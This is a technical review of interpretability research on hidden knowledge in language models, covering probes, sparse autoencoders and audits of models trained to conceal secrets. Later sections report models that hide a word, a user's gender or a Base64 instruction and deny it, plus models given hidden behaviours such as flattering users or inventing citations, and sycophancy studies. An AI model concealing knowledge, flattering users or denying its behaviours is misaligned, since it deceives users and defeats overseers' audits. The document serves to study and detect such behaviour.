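| Regime | Logit margin | Probe | What could recover the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks cases well | Ranks cases well | A different threshold |
| Concealed | Close to guessing | Ranks cases well | Access to hidden states |
| Undetected | Close to guessing | Close to guessing | Neither a new threshold nor this probe |

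The smallest model was mostly miscalibrated on the logic task, with a small concealed part. The team also tested it on a task in which an ant moves around a grid and the model must judge whether a statement of the ant's final position is true. Every false position was the correct endpoint of another path, so the statement alone did not show whether it was true. On paths of four to six steps, the margin reached only 0.54 and the probe 0.58, which puts the task in the undetected regime.

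On paths of two or three steps, the margin reached 0.59 and the probe 0.70, a gap of 0.118, which is larger than on the logic task. The margin captured less than half of the probe's advantage over guessing, compared with more than four fifths on the logic task. This test had the strictest control against surface clues, and its output also left out the most of what the probe found. The finding that most hidden knowledge is already in the output may be specific to the logic task.

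Gemma's replies about the bus mix the first two regimes. When the researchers asked it to check each candidate, it gave "BMW Group", "Volvo Buses", "BMW" and "Volvo" each a probability above 0.92 of being correct. Its threshold was clearly too low, but no other threshold would have classified more than four of the six candidates correctly. The usual cut-off of 0.5 was too high for the probe and would have rejected both correct answers, but a cut-off between 0.065 and 0.080 would have classified all six candidates correctly.

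### When the answer's appearance is enough

Villuri and colleagues also tested probes on conclusions that the models wrote themselves, which is closer to the set-up of most earlier work. They compared the probes with a classifier that used only ten surface features of the written answer, such as its length, format and completeness.

The comparison between surface features and probes depended on how the team graded the answers. With a simple keyword rule, surface features reached an AUC of 0.870 on new material and the probes reached 0.856. Two leading language models then judged the answers, which lowered the share marked correct from 15.7% to 5.5% under the strict standard. For the model with 4 billion parameters, surface features now reached 0.947 and the probe 0.818. The tested models usually failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, so the failures were visible in the text.

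A probe may also seem to predict an error before the model starts to answer. But in the same experiment, four measures of the question's difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted correctness on new material better than every probe. Villuri and colleagues stress that the hidden states could still contain more information than this, although this kind of experiment can't establish that they do.

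### How much of the gap in factual knowledge remains

A misplaced threshold cannot explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because *K* depends only on the order of the answers to one question, and moving a threshold does not change that order. Their third external method calculates the probability of "correct" from the scores of just two options, so this probability rises and falls with the difference between those scores. *Inside-Out* therefore already contained a close equivalent of the logit margin baseline, which Villuri and colleagues list among the steps that earlier work had left open.

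The remaining gaps differ widely in size. In relative terms, the probe's AUC on the logic task was 9% higher than the margin's in the smallest model and less than 1% higher in the largest, while the gap in *K* on factual questions was 14% to 57%. AUC and *K* are different measures, but a larger gap on factual questions is plausible because the model must retrieve something from its weights to answer them, whereas the logic questions contain everything needed to answer them.

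The results on logic suggest two ways the measured factual gap could be too large. The first is the wording of the external test. Gekhman and colleagues had the model reply with the letter A for "correct" or B for "incorrect". Villuri and colleagues found that larger models could confuse such letters badly. In one arrangement, where B meant that the conclusion was supported, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, almost exactly the reverse of the right order. That didn't happen in *Inside-Out*, where this method beat the other external ones every time. But the model might have ranked the answers even better with another wording, which would shrink the gap.

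The probe could also have learned in part to recognise names written in the style of the database. Every positive example in its training data matched the database's wording exactly, while the negative examples came from high-temperature sampling, which can produce odd text. In the 7.2% of questions where the model never produced a correct answer, the correct candidate came from the database and all the other candidates came from the model. *Inside-Out* compares the probe only with the model's outputs, so a classifier trained on the text of the same questions and answers would be a useful further comparison.

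Other features of the design make surface clues less of a problem than in the experiment with written conclusions. The answers are short names, so there are few fragments to detect. The difficulty of a question cannot affect the ranking of answers to it. The probe also improved the choice among answers that the models had produced themselves, where the source of the text cannot indicate which answer is correct. These three models therefore do seem to have hidden factual knowledge, but 40% is probably nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle.

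### Probes that fail on new material

Gekhman and colleagues trained and tested their probe on the same four kinds of question. Searching a model for all its stored knowledge would require a probe that also works on kinds of question it wasn't trained on. The evidence for such probes is mixed.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using true and false statements about definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these five kinds worked well on the others. The team then tested the probes on sycophantic answers, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. They asked the model science and mathematics questions from MMLU, then asked again with an invented biography of a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular option. They paired cases in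 which the model switched to the user's choice with cases in which it kept its own.

The probes had an AUC of about 0.55, barely better than guessing, on answers the model gave when the prompt included the user's opinion. This is a serious failure for anyone looking for hidden knowledge, since the model had just given different answers without that opinion. The probes did equally badly when a prompt told the model to play a dishonest person.

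But a single probe trained on all the kinds of data performed well on each of them. The hidden states already contained a direction that worked for sycophantic answers, but probes trained on narrower data had found a different one. Chat training seems to move these directions apart. In the model without it, probes for other kinds of truth reached 0.74 on sycophantic answers, compared with 0.62 in the chat model.

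*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) reports that a probe trained to separate true statements from false ones failed to separate real citations from invented ones. Naboulsi trained the probe on about 4,000 statements, using a model with 8 billion parameters. On new statements of the same kind, it reached an AUC of 0.947, close to the top of the 0.83 to 0.95 range that Orgad and colleagues reported for their probes. On 4,587 citations that the model had written, about half of them invented, its AUC was 0.434, and no layer gave more than 0.528. It did no better than twenty probes trained on shuffled labels, which scored between 0.398 and 0.625.

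A new probe, trained on citations and tested on citations from other questions, scored 0.886. A measure of each question's difficulty scored only about 0.5, so difficulty doesn't explain the result, but the probe may still have relied on clues in the wording of invented citations. The experiment used a compressed copy of one small model, and Naboulsi lacked the computing power to test the larger model he had planned to include.

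*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) attributes such failures to a change in how information about correctness relates to the hidden state, rather than to a loss of that information. Probes that predict whether an answer is correct got worse on new kinds of material, especially with long answers, but still worked when researchers trained and tested them on each kind separately. In medical questions, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that negation and a change of source material made truth probes fail, while a change in language style made little difference.

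### Low scores without absence, high scores without use

These cases show why a low linear-probe score is weak evidence that a model lacks some knowledge. If Naboulsi had stopped after the first probe, he might have concluded that invented citations leave no trace in the hidden states. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes the same point about nonlinear structure. Superposition can also make a linear probe fail where another decoder would succeed. So "undetected" is a better name than "absence" for Villuri and colleagues' third regime, though they use both.

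A more flexible probe can detect more, but its success is harder to interpret. With enough capacity, the probe could work out an answer itself from the words of the question, which the hidden states also contain.

A high probe score also does not establish that the model uses the information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes the best-known test for use, amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021. They removed the information that a probe relied on and measured the effect on the model's behaviour. A probe's accuracy was a poor predictor of the size of that effect. The test is difficult to do well because the edit has to remove all of the targeted property without damaging anything else.

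A linear probe can miss information that a network uses and find information that the same network doesn't use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models trained to count objects. In the middle layers, the positions that correspond to objects influenced the final count, although a linear probe could barely read the count from them. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from those positions accurately, but changing them had no effect on the answer, apparently because the network had already passed on the information it needed.

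Ying and colleagues found something similar for truth. Pushing the hidden states along a direction specific to one kind of statement made the model more confident in correct answers, but pushing them along the general direction, which predicted truth across all the kinds, made its answers slightly worse. The direction most useful to an outside observer may therefore play no part in how the model answers.

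The logit margin avoids this problem because it directly decides between YES and NO. The probe in *Inside-Out* does not avoid it, and it also uses hidden states that the model computes after reading a proposed answer. When someone asks Gemma who makes the Volvo B58, there is no proposed answer to read. The probe's result is evidence that Gemma's weights contain something that helps it recognise "Volvo Buses" when the name appears, but it does not show whether any hidden state contains that name when Gemma begins to write "BMW".

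## What sparse autoencoders find, and what they leave out

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that learns a long list of directions from a model's hidden states, without labels. Researchers work out afterwards what each direction stands for, so they may find properties they would not have thought to test, whereas a linear probe can only look for a property they have named in advance.

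### How a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary

An SAE takes a hidden state *h* and tries to rebuild it from a few entries in a large dictionary. Researchers call these entries latents. Each latent *i* has an encoder direction *e*ᵢ, a constant *b*ᵢ and a decoder direction *d*ᵢ, and training adjusts all three. The encoder computes how active each latent is:

*a*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ·*h* + *b*ᵢ)

The decoder then adds up the decoder directions in those proportions, plus a constant list of numbers *c*:

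*ĥ* = *c* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*d*ₙ

This sum has the same form as the weighted sum of feature directions in the linear representation hypothesis. If the hypothesis holds and training goes well, the decoder directions should match the model's feature directions. Training tries to make the following quantity small, averaged over many hidden states:

loss = |*h* − *ĥ*|² + λ(*a*₁|*d*₁| + *a*₂|*d*₂| + … + *a*ₙ|*d*ₙ|)

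The squared term is the reconstruction error. The rest is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity, and λ sets its weight. The penalty includes the lengths |*d*ᵢ| because the SAE could otherwise lower it by halving every activity and doubling the length of every direction, without changing the reconstruction.

The three directions at 120 degrees from the earlier example show the effect of the penalty. They add up to zero, so an SAE can rebuild the direction of A exactly by setting A to 1, or by setting A to 2 and B and C to 1 each. The penalty is λ for the first solution and 4λ for the second, so training favours the first, which has a single active latent. The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate the feature's size. If only A is active, with value *a*, the loss is (1 − *a*)² + λ*a*, which is lowest at *a* = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the SAE would therefore assign a value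 of 0.9 to a feature of size 1.

Newer designs often limit the number of active latents instead. A TopK SAE keeps the *k* most active latents for each hidden state and sets the others to zero. A BatchTopK SAE applies the limit to a whole batch, so some hidden states can use more latents than others.

The encoder is a linear map followed by a simple function, much like a single layer of the model. The near-quadratic width requirement that Garg and colleagues proved for such readouts also applies to it. An SAE with this kind of encoder can therefore fail to separate features that a slower decoder could recover.

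Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on hidden states from the model's middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active for each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the hidden states. About 2% of the latents in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so the largest had only about 12 million working latents.

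The figure of 300 is a rough guide to how many features are active at once, which largely determines how much interference a layer has. In the layer with 4,096 dimensions and 16,384 features considered earlier, 300 active features would produce a typical interference of 0.23. With a threshold of 0.5, the next layer would wrongly detect about 265 inactive features, almost as many as the 300 that are active. But the true number of active features in Claude could be quite different, because the sparsity penalty partly determines how many latents are active and the reconstruction leaves out up to 35% of the variance.

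### How researchers describe and test latents

Each latent in a trained SAE has a direction but no name. To name a latent, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and have a language model write a short description of what those texts have in common. To test the description, they give it to another language model, which predicts whether the latent will be active on new texts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used up to 15 texts to write each description and 100 to test it. Half of the test texts activated the latent, so guessing would score 50%.

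A good score on this test shows that the description fits the texts, but the model may still not use the latent's direction. Templeton and colleagues tested whether Claude used its latents by changing them while it was running. One latent was active on misspelled variable names in three programming languages and on errors such as division by zero, but not on a misspelled English word. Raising this latent on correct code made Claude predict an error message, and pushing it far below zero on faulty code made Claude predict the output the code would have produced without the bug.

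These experiments set the latents to values far outside their normal range, so they show what a latent can do to the model's behaviour, but not necessarily what it does in ordinary use. Switching off a latent that is already active is a better test of ordinary use. The team gave Claude a text in which John says he wants to be alone, and looked for the latents that mattered most to the prediction that he feels sad. The two with the largest effect represented sadness and a wish to be alone. Two of the most active latents merely tracked the words "be" and "alone" and had less influence on the answer, so a strongly active latent may contribute little to it.

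An inactive latent is weak evidence that the model has not represented the latent's subject. Templeton and colleagues could check that the text was about the Golden Gate Bridge whenever the bridge latent was strongly active, but they had no rigorous way to measure how reliably a latent becomes active when its subject appears. The bridge latent did pass a basic check on descriptions of the bridge in several languages.

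### What latents show about benchmarks

Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, used an SAE's dictionary in place of the missing list of stored knowledge, to find out what benchmarks leave out. They ran a model on every benchmark question and recorded the average activity of each latent per token, so that long questions would not count for more than short ones. They treated each labelled latent as a concept and defined its coverage as

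coverage = total activity of the concept ÷ average total activity of all concepts

A coverage of 1 means the benchmark activates the concept as much as the average one. The team then averaged coverage over a set of benchmarks and counted a concept as missing if the result was below e⁻⁵, about 0.7% of the average.

They also calculated the model's score on each concept by averaging its scores on all the questions, weighted by the concept's activity on each. If a concept has an activity of 3 on a question the model gets right and 1 on a question it gets wrong, the model's score on that concept is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%.

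The main results are for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on ten benchmarks of factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning and social bias. The dictionary had more than 45,000 latents. Only 314 concepts, about 1%, were missing from all ten benchmarks, but each benchmark except one missed at least 30%. Most of those omissions are harmless because the missing concepts are irrelevant to what the benchmark tests, as cooking is to mathematics. When a language model judged which concepts were relevant to each benchmark, it selected between 4.9% and 34.5% of the dictionary.

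Some of the gaps do look like oversights. AGI Eval, a set of exam questions, lacked a concept described as "the need for thorough and objective assessment of evidence". The concepts missing from all ten benchmarks included the assistant explaining its limitations and the classification of products or activities under regulations. In a separate analysis using the model Qwen3-4B, MMLU did not cover the Arab Spring or the Cuban Missile Crisis. SWE-Bench, a test of software repair, contained little about compilation or computer security, and none of the twelve projects behind its questions is a compiler or a security tool.

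The 1% figure is weak evidence of how many facts the benchmarks miss. A dictionary of 45,000 latents can only describe fairly broad concepts, and a passing mention is enough to activate one. The concepts with the most coverage included English Premier League football, especially the Manchester teams, although none of the ten benchmarks is designed to test football knowledge. Bohacek and colleagues warn that a model can activate a concept without being competent at it. They also note that a low score may only mean that a concept appears in difficult questions.

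The team tested the stability of the results by repeating the analysis 100 times, each time dropping a random fifth of the questions. The scores barely changed. An SAE for a different model, Gemma 2 2B, gave similar themes but not the same individual concepts. These checks make it unlikely that a few odd questions or one peculiar SAE produced the broad pattern, but they do not test whether the description of any particular latent is correct.

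### Boroughs that Claude knew and the dictionary lacked

An SAE can also miss knowledge that the model shows when asked a simple question. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to list the boroughs of London, it named them all, and it could also name tens of streets in many of them. But in the largest dictionary, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs and found none for the other 13 or so.

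If the researchers had relied on the dictionary alone, they would have underestimated Claude's knowledge of a subject it could describe in detail. The Volvo bus case was the reverse, because the probe did better than the model's own answer. Any conclusion about what a model knows therefore needs both kinds of test.

Part of the shortfall may come from how the team searched. For concepts of this kind, they gave Claude a short phrase naming the concept and took the five most active latents on the phrase's last token. A language model described those latents, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. This search would miss a borough whose latent ranked below fifth or had a poor description. Several broader latents can also identify something in combination. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A missing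 latent therefore doesn't mean that the reconstruction has lost the information.

Rarity explains much of the rest. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, Templeton and colleagues compared how often a word appeared in training text with whether a dictionary had a latent for it. A dictionary had a 50% chance of having the latent when the word's frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. For the largest dictionary, that is roughly once in 12 million tokens. They conclude that finding a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would take about a billion working latents.

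Training such a dictionary would take an enormous amount of compute. The compute required grows with the number of latents multiplied by the amount of data. If an SAE requires a fixed number of examples of each concept, the data it needs grows in proportion to the number of latents, so the compute grows with the square of that number. Going from 12 million working latents to a billion would then take about 7,000 times as much compute.

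SAEs are therefore weakest on the obscure facts that benchmarks are also most likely to leave out. A mention of who made the Volvo B58 may well appear less than once in a billion tokens. If the same rule held for the dictionary Bohacek and colleagues used, that dictionary would have latents mainly for concepts that appear at least once in about 45,000 tokens. This is a long extrapolation from dictionaries more than 20 times as large, and the rule describes single words, but it suggests how coarse the coverage study must be.

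### What the reconstruction leaves out

SAE reconstructions of Claude's hidden states left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. This remainder could include rare features, features that do not lie along directions, and errors in the values of features that the SAE did find. The percentage alone doesn't show how much knowledge the remainder contains, because a rare feature adds almost nothing to the average error. An SAE can miss thousands of rare features and still reconstruct hidden states well.

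Korznikov and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data in which they knew every feature. They spread 3,200 random directions through 100 dimensions and activated about 20 at a time. Some features were active in one example out of 16 and others in only one out of 300,000. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with exactly 3,200 latents. All four explained 71% of the variance, but three found only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the best, TopK, found 43%. Nearly all the directions they found belonged to the most frequent features.

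The same three designs also missed almost all of the directions even when every feature was equally common, though they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK found three out of 3,200. TopK found 99.9%, so the hidden states contained enough information to identify the directions. The other designs had learned different directions that reconstructed the data fairly well.

This test may be harder than reading a real layer. With 20 features active in 100 dimensions, the typical interference is about 0.45, close to the level in the earlier example with 1,000 active features in 4,096 dimensions, where the next layer made constant errors. If real layers have less interference, SAEs could recover more of their features than this test suggests. Korznikov and colleagues argue the opposite, that real models would be harder because their features are correlated, while the artificial features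 were independent. The experiment still shows that the share of variance explained is a poor measure of how many features an SAE has found.

### Splitting and absorption

The number of latents is also a poor guide to the number of features in a model. In the smallest dictionary for Claude, Templeton and colleagues found a latent for San Francisco. The middle dictionary had two related latents in its place, and the largest had eleven narrower ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. Larger dictionaries also had latents with no counterpart in the smaller ones, such as a group about earthquakes.

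Splitting affects any count of the gaps in a benchmark. With the smallest dictionary, a single question about San Francisco would cover the whole subject, but with the largest it might cover one latent and leave ten uncovered, even though the model and the benchmark are the same. The share of missing concepts that Bohacek and colleagues report therefore depends on the dictionary as well as the benchmark.

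Absorption is a related problem, in which other latents represent part of a concept that one main latent should cover. Suppose a model represents "Volvo" and "bus" along two directions of length 1 at right angles, and an SAE has a latent for each. A text about a Volvo bus activates both, for a penalty of 2λ. A single "Volvo bus" latent pointing along their sum would rebuild the same hidden state for a penalty of only √2λ, or about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours an SAE whose general "Volvo" latent stays inactive on Volvo buses. A researcher who checked only that latent might wrongly conclude that the model does not represent the bus as a Volvo.

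More training data does not reliably reduce absorption. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on 5 million to 500 million tokens, and those trained on less data often had less absorption.

### Dictionaries that change from run to run

In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data from different random starting points and found that only about 30% of the latents matched, as Chanin reports in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). If latents were the model's own features, each run should have produced the same dictionary.

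Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues asked how much training data an SAE needs before its latents become stable. They compared each SAE with a reference trained on 500 million tokens and counted the latents that had a close one-to-one match. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, the share rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Yet reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, so two SAEs can rebuild hidden states about equally well from almost entirely different latents. The 29% is close to the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found between complete training runs. If the limit is also about 30% here, training on more than 50 million tokens would not make the latents much more reproducible, though the two studies used different models and settings.

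One reply to this objection is that the unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, as Gerasimov and others found in work cited by Ghosh and colleagues. These latents also cluster in small groups of dimensions that stay the same from run to run. Each run seems to produce different axes within the same space, much as two maps of one city can use differently rotated grids. This fits Peng and colleagues' finding that the most common latents persisted as dictionaries grew.

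The reply holds for much of the information in a dictionary, but not for the individual latents. A researcher who finds a worrying latent can't be confident that another run would find it too, and its label may describe only one of several ways to divide the same space. A simple check would be to train a second SAE and look for the latent again.

### Comparisons with plain probes

Because nobody knows the true features of a language model, researchers have also judged SAEs by whether they help with practical tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested them on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether an athlete played basketball. Most of the work used Gemma 2 9B, the model in the bus example.

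To build an SAE probe, the researchers picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a linear classifier on them. The competing methods used the hidden states directly. For each task, the researchers used separate validation data to choose a method, once with SAE probes among the options and once without.

With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was chosen for only 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. This is not too surprising, since the encoder computes the latents from the hidden state and cannot add information to it. An SAE could still help where data are poor, by giving the classifier a short list of meaningful properties. The researchers therefore tried small training sets, unbalanced classes and wrong labels, but including SAE probes produced no average gain in any of these conditions.

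They also trained probes on one kind of text and tested them on another, such as text in another language. SAE probes often did worse than ordinary probes, partly because some of the chosen latents matched the training data by accident. For example, a probe for mentions of a living room included a latent for scientific equipment. On this task and one other, removing latents that seemed irrelevant improved the result.

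According to Chanin, the results in a 2025 report by Google DeepMind's interpretability team agreed with these findings on a safety-related probing task. The team announced in the report's title that it was giving SAE research a lower priority. Chanin also cites Wu and colleagues, who found that steering a model with SAE latents worked less well than prompting it.

When someone already has labelled examples of the knowledge they want to find, the evidence favours an ordinary probe over an SAE. An SAE's failure to detect a known property is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

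### Near-random dictionaries and unreliable tests

SAEs could still be valuable if their latents revealed how a model represents things. The usual evidence for this is that latents have clear descriptions, pick out familiar concepts and allow precise edits. Korznikov and colleagues asked whether an SAE could do all this without learning the right directions. They started each decoder direction at random and kept it close to its starting direction during training, with an inner product of at least 0.8. The table compares these restricted SAEs with fully trained ones, mainly on Gemma 2 2B.

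| Test | Fully trained | Kept near random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these tests cannot certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The conclusion is reasonable, but the restricted dictionaries were less random than they sound, because the restriction left considerable room for learning. An inner product of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees, which is enough to reach an inner product of about 0.6 with almost any feature direction. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.02.

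Directions that stayed completely fixed are a stricter comparison. They explained only 58% of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing facts, clearly below the trained SAEs. But in one setting they scored 0.70 on detecting a concept with one latent, the same as the trained SAEs. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, one is likely to match a broad concept such as a language or a topic by chance.

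The tests are also noisy. Chanin audited SAEBench, the main collection of these tests, by repeating tests on the same SAE, following scores during training and using artificial data with known features. For detection with one latent, scores from two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 to be reliably different, so one run of each could not have reliably separated 0.72 from 0.69.

Two SAEBench tests failed badly as measures of SAE quality. The first measures whether switching off latents removes a false association that a probe has learned, and the second measures whether switching them off damages only the intended probe. In some settings, scores on both fell as the SAEs received more training. On artificial data, the first test ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones.

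The most reliable test was based on the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues, but even that was poor at separating similar SAEs. Only seven of 34 measures could distinguish four variants of one design with confidence. Some tests were also too easy. When a probe could use 16 latents to detect a feature within the dictionary's range, nearly every trained SAE scored above 99%, even though the SAEs' true match to the features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect.

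### Candidates that nobody named

The comparisons with plain probes all start from a property that researchers have already labelled, which is the task probes are designed for. The argument for SAEs is strongest where no labels exist. Someone who wants to know what a benchmark overlooks can't train a probe for every possible omission, but can read through a list of latents that the benchmark rarely activates. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that SAEs may be useful for tasks they didn't test, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict on the method.

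A latent also doesn't need to be as reliable for discovery as for detection. A false lead wastes some time, while a false reading from a monitor could cause someone to trust an unsafe answer. If an SAE suggests that MMLU doesn't adequately cover the Cuban Missile Crisis, a test writer can search the benchmark for questions about it and write new ones. The new questions measure what the model knows about the crisis, whether or not the latent was one of the model's real features.

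But it is not clear that SAEs are better at discovery than simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested them on tasks closer to discovery, such as finding mislabelled data and misleading patterns in a dataset. SAEs seemed promising at first, but the team then got similar results without them. Near-random dictionaries also produce latents with convincing descriptions, so a plausible list of concepts is not enough to show that a trained SAE helps. A useful test would be to repeat the study by Bohacek and colleagues with a near-random dictionary and see whether it points to the same gaps. If it did, the gaps might still be real, but a trained SAE would not be necessary to find them.

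A test of discovery also needs a known answer, so researchers have tried SAEs on models with planted secrets. Those secrets usually affect much of what the model writes, so an SAE has many chances to pick them up, but it has very few chances to pick up a single obscure fact. If a dictionary for Gemma has latents for Volvo and for buses but none for the B58, those latents could lead a researcher to ask about Volvo's buses in general, but the model number would still have to come from a person or a database.

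## Tests on models with knowledge deliberately hidden

When a method finds no hidden knowledge in an ordinary language model, researchers can't tell whether the method failed or the knowledge was never there. To avoid this problem, they train models to store a particular piece of information without revealing it, then test different methods of finding it. Because they know the right answer, they can count each method's failures as well as its successes.

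### A secret word

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, the model in the bus example, to play a game like Taboo. Each version gives hints about one common noun, such as "smile", but never writes it. The training conversations also omitted the word, so each version had to infer it from the hints.

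The team tried two ways of finding the word in the model's hidden states. The first was the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to a hidden state from an earlier layer to get next-token probabilities at that point. In the version that hid "smile", the probability of that word peaked around layers 30 to 37, although the model never wrote it. The researchers averaged the probabilities at layer 32 over a whole response, removed the tokens the model had written, and took the most likely of those left. The second method was to run a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and take the tokens that matched its most active latents.

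They compared these methods with several that use only the model's output, with ten attempts on each version.

| Method | Versions whose word it found at least once | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts designed to trick the model | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Having the model complete a sentence, before any hints | 15% | 2% |
| The same, after three turns of the game | 70% | 57.5% |
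| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, one guess | 35% | 16.5% |
| SAE, one guess | 35% | 12% |
| Logit lens, five guesses | 75% | 35% |
| SAE, five guesses | 55% | 35% |

The internal methods did better than asking for the word or trying to trick the model, but worse than a second model that only read the hints. Cywiński and colleagues give that result little weight because a model hiding an objective would not give clues about it. The scoring in the rows with five guesses is also lenient, since ten attempts allow up to 50 different guesses at one word.

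The game is a favourable setting for any readout because the model needs the word to write its hints, so the word is probably active in the hidden state for much of each response. This could also explain why sentence completion worked much better after three turns than before the game started. There is no evidence that the maker of the Volvo B58 is active in Gemma's hidden state in the same way.

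### An auditor with and without tools

A larger study followed in October 2025. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of secret-keeping model:

- **Secret word.** Gemma gives hints about a word, as before.
- **User's gender.** Gemma learns from 500 examples to answer as if every user were a woman, or in other versions a man, and denies knowing this.
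- **Coded instruction.** Llama 3.3 70B follows an instruction that reaches it in Base64, a standard way of rewriting text as letters, digits and symbols, and refuses to say what the instruction is.

A smaller language model, the auditor, tried to guess the secret. It was given the kind of secret to look for, one question and the tested model's response, sometimes with a tool's output. Some questions asked for the secret directly, and others were ordinary questions whose answers might contain clues. The figures for the word and the gender are percentages of correct guesses. For the coded instruction, the auditor had five guesses, and the figure is a score out of 100 for how close in meaning the best guess was to the instruction.

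| What the auditor saw | Word: ordinary / direct | Gender: ordinary / direct | Instruction: ordinary / direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and response only | 42.1 / 1.1 | 51.8 / 50.5 | 23.7 / 13.4 |
| With logit lens tokens | 84.0 / 4.1 | 68.2 / 66.2 | 18.5 / 21.4 |
| With the tokens most similar to the hidden state | 85.1 / 2.8 | 55.7 / 57.9 | 48.8 / 52.2 |
| With descriptions of SAE latents | 62.4 / 1.4 | 85.4 / 87.0 | 19.9 / 26.3 |
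| With the tokens most similar to SAE latents | 84.7 / 2.9 | 57.6 / 60.7 | 35.0 / 42.5 |
| With the model's completion of a reply | – / 4.3 | – / 95.5 | – / 95.9 |
| With the model's completion of a user's message | – / 7.2 | – / 97.7 | – / 96.8 |

As a control, the team ran the internal tools on the original models, which had never learned the secrets. Given descriptions of SAE latents, the auditor scored 50% on gender, which is chance, and logit lens tokens lowered its success on the secret word from 42.1% to 19.4%. The improvements in the table therefore came from the secret and not from the extra text. The coded instruction was a partial exception, because the original Llama could already decode some Base64.

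The internal tools usually helped with ordinary questions, although two of the four made the auditor worse at guessing the coded instruction. On direct questions, the best output-only method beat every internal tool for all three secrets. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving its secret, which leaves little to read in the hidden state. This explanation is consistent with the results for the secret word, where no method worked well, but not with those for the user's gender, which SAE descriptions revealed just as often when the model refused to answer.

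The best internal tool also depended on the secret. SAE descriptions were the best for gender but the worst of the four for the secret word. An auditor who did not know what kind of secret to expect would have had no good way to choose a tool.

The choice of training data greatly affected the results. For an earlier draft, Cywiński's team trained the word and gender models only on conversations related to the secret. This biased the models' hidden states towards the secret and made the internal tools look unrealistically good at finding the word. For the final version, the team added ten times as much unrelated chat. The first study seems to have used only conversations from the game, so its figures for the logit lens and the SAE may also be too high.

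*Activation Oracles* (2025) later tested the same models with a newer internal method, in which a language model answers questions about another model's hidden states. This method did better than all the earlier internal methods and matched or beat the best output-only method on two of the three secrets. The exception was presumably the coded instruction, where it scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier internal method and about 96% for the output-only methods.

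### Hidden behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (February 2026) studied hidden behaviours rather than secrets. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or invented documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. An investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour.

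The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The most useful tool, which had another model write many different passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The logit lens and SAEs added little for any type of model. The researchers applied both while the target answered 50 generic questions, so a behaviour that none of these questions triggered may never have been active in the hidden states.

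How well a method appears to work can depend heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour in their test models. The best tool worked in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall average was 58.0%, which implies that it worked in only about 31% of runs on the models trained on conversations.

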